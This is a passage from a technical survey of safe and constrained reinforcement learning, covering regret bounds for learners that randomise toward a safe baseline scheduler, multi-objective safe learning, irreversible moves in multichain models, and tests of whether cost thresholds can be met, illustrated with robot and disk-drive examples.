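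The guarantee is weaker than "zero violation" suggests. In a quarter of the episodes, the learner follows a candidate whose true cost may be 16, and the expected cost stays within the limit only because it is averaged over the coin toss. This is acceptable if the budget only has to hold on average, but it does not protect a patient or a machine that happens to get the candidate.

For an existing algorithm of this type, Zuo and Stradi improve the regret bound over T episodes from √T/d² to √T/d. They then remove most of the remaining dependence on d. The largest margin that any scheduler achieves, ρ, can be much larger than d, so their algorithm first searches for a better baseline. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's margin, and stops when the second is at least half the first. The new baseline then has a margin of at least ρ/2. The regret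 is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

For d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is about 11,000, compared with 100,000 for √T/d.

They also prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the model. The second term comes from a case with two attractive actions, where one is safe with margin ρ and the other breaks the limit. The learner doesn't know which is which, so to stay safe it can try them with a total probability of at most about d/ρ. Their costs differ by about ρ, so each try provides information of order ρ². The learner therefore gains information of order dρ per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes, or 1,000 in the example, to tell the two actions apart.

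*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of random choice when there are several rewards to maximise and limits on costs. A user gives each reward a weight. The learner measures how far each reward falls short of its best safe value and minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall.

This method reaches trade-offs that a weighted sum misses. For the robot that chooses between going and holding, the best output is 0.8 and the best safety is 1. With equal weights and little smoothing, the method's target is an output of about 0.53 and a safety of about 0.73, each 0.27 below its best value. Maximizing an equally weighted sum would give the corner with output 0.4 and safety 1, and no weights would make a point between the corners the only maximizer.

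After T episodes, the result is within order 1/√T of the best safe one, but the bound also contains the inverse square of the baseline's margin. This version returns a single memoryless scheduler, defined by averaging the occupancy measures of all the schedulers used. Those measures depend on the true transition probabilities, so a learner with only estimates can only approximate the average. In a second version, the learner explores before it knows the weights and can then compute a safe scheduler for any weights without further trials.

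Li and colleagues also handle cases where the learner starts with less information. If it is given a safe scheduler but not the scheduler's costs, it runs that scheduler until it has measured the costs well enough. If it is given no safe scheduler, it has to search for one, and the total violation is then bounded by a constant instead of zero.

### One irreversible move

Each episode gives the learner a fresh start. Without episodes, a learner in a multichain model can lose reward permanently through a mistake it had no way to avoid. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) describes a run that starts in one state and can move to either of two others, where it stays forever. One of these earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing. There are two actions and two possible models, which differ only in which action leads to the state that earns 1.

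The learner visits the start state only once and has to choose an action there before it has learned anything. If it takes the first action with probability p, its expected average is p in one model and 1 − p in the other. Its regret is therefore at least T/2, up to a constant, in at least one of the models, whatever the rest of its algorithm does.

In the same example, a scheduler that knows the model earns 1, so a threshold of 0.6 is achievable in both models. But no learner can meet that threshold in both, because the best it can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a fair coin.

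In weakly communicating models, the learner can return and try the other action. Wang and Si prove that average regret can go to zero in every such model. They use existing single-reward algorithms and restart them every period, with each period twice as long as the last.

Yu and Heidt give a learning algorithm for multichain models. It needs the transition graph, which records which moves are possible but not how likely they are. The algorithm uses the graph to divide the model into groups of states that can reach each other, learns the best average reward within each group, and then learns which groups to stay in. A single run may never reach some groups, so the algorithm generally needs several runs or a simulator. It handles only a single reward, without thresholds.

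With such data, one could also write the full program optimistically by replacing both x(s,a) and y(s,a) with flows over (s,a,s'). Each flow would imply its own transition probabilities, and the two sets of probabilities might differ. Requiring them to agree would bring back products of unknowns. Without that requirement, the program remains linear and never rules out an achievable vector, but it may accept vectors that no single model in the confidence set allows.

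### When the thresholds cannot be met

Most of these guarantees assume that the thresholds are achievable. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) criticizes the same assumption in safe learning for problems without states, where each action returns noisy measurements. It proposes testing the assumption by estimating the largest margin by which any choice can meet all the constraints. The constraints are feasible if this margin is at least zero. The tests use bounds on random fluctuations that hold at all times, so the learner can keep checking and stop as soon as the sign of the margin is clear.

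The same idea works with states. The optimistic program gives an upper estimate of the margin, and Zuo and Stradi already compute such an estimate to find a better baseline. If the upper estimate is negative, no scheduler meets the thresholds in any model in the confidence set, so with high probability the thresholds are infeasible. If the pessimistic estimate for some scheduler is positive, that scheduler meets the thresholds. If neither condition holds, the learner needs more data.

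The drive can average at most 1 watt with start-ups in at most 5% of the steps only if the request probability is at most 1/11, or about 0.091. The true value is 0.1, so the learner has to rule out every value up to 1/11, which takes about 4,400 steps with the drive off. If the start-up limit is 5.5%, just below the 5.56% that the drive needs, it takes about 440,000 steps. In general, a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much data, and if the margin is zero, the learner may never reach a conclusion.

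A learner can also produce a certificate if the reward inequality holds for every model in the confidence set. The earlier certificate for the drive, with a weight of 18 on each start-up, is valid for every request probability of at least 0.1. If the weight is 19 and b is 21 when the drive is on or off, the certificate is valid for every probability of at least 2/21, or about 0.095. The weighted total is then at least 2 per step for any choice, while the limits allow 1 + 19 · 0.05 = 1.95. The arithmetic is exact, so the only uncertainty in the conclusion comes from the confidence interval.

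In multichain models, data alone may never be enough to decide whether the thresholds can be met. The robot that chooses between going and holding cannot meet the thresholds (0.6, 0.7), because it can never get from base to site. If each step at base instead led to site with probability one in a billion, every run would end at site, where the robot can earn (0.65, 0.7), and it could meet the thresholds.

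After 1,000 steps at base without such a move, a probability of 0.003 per step is still plausible. More steps lower this figure but never bring it to zero, so the learner can conclude that the thresholds are infeasible only if someone tells it that the move is impossible.
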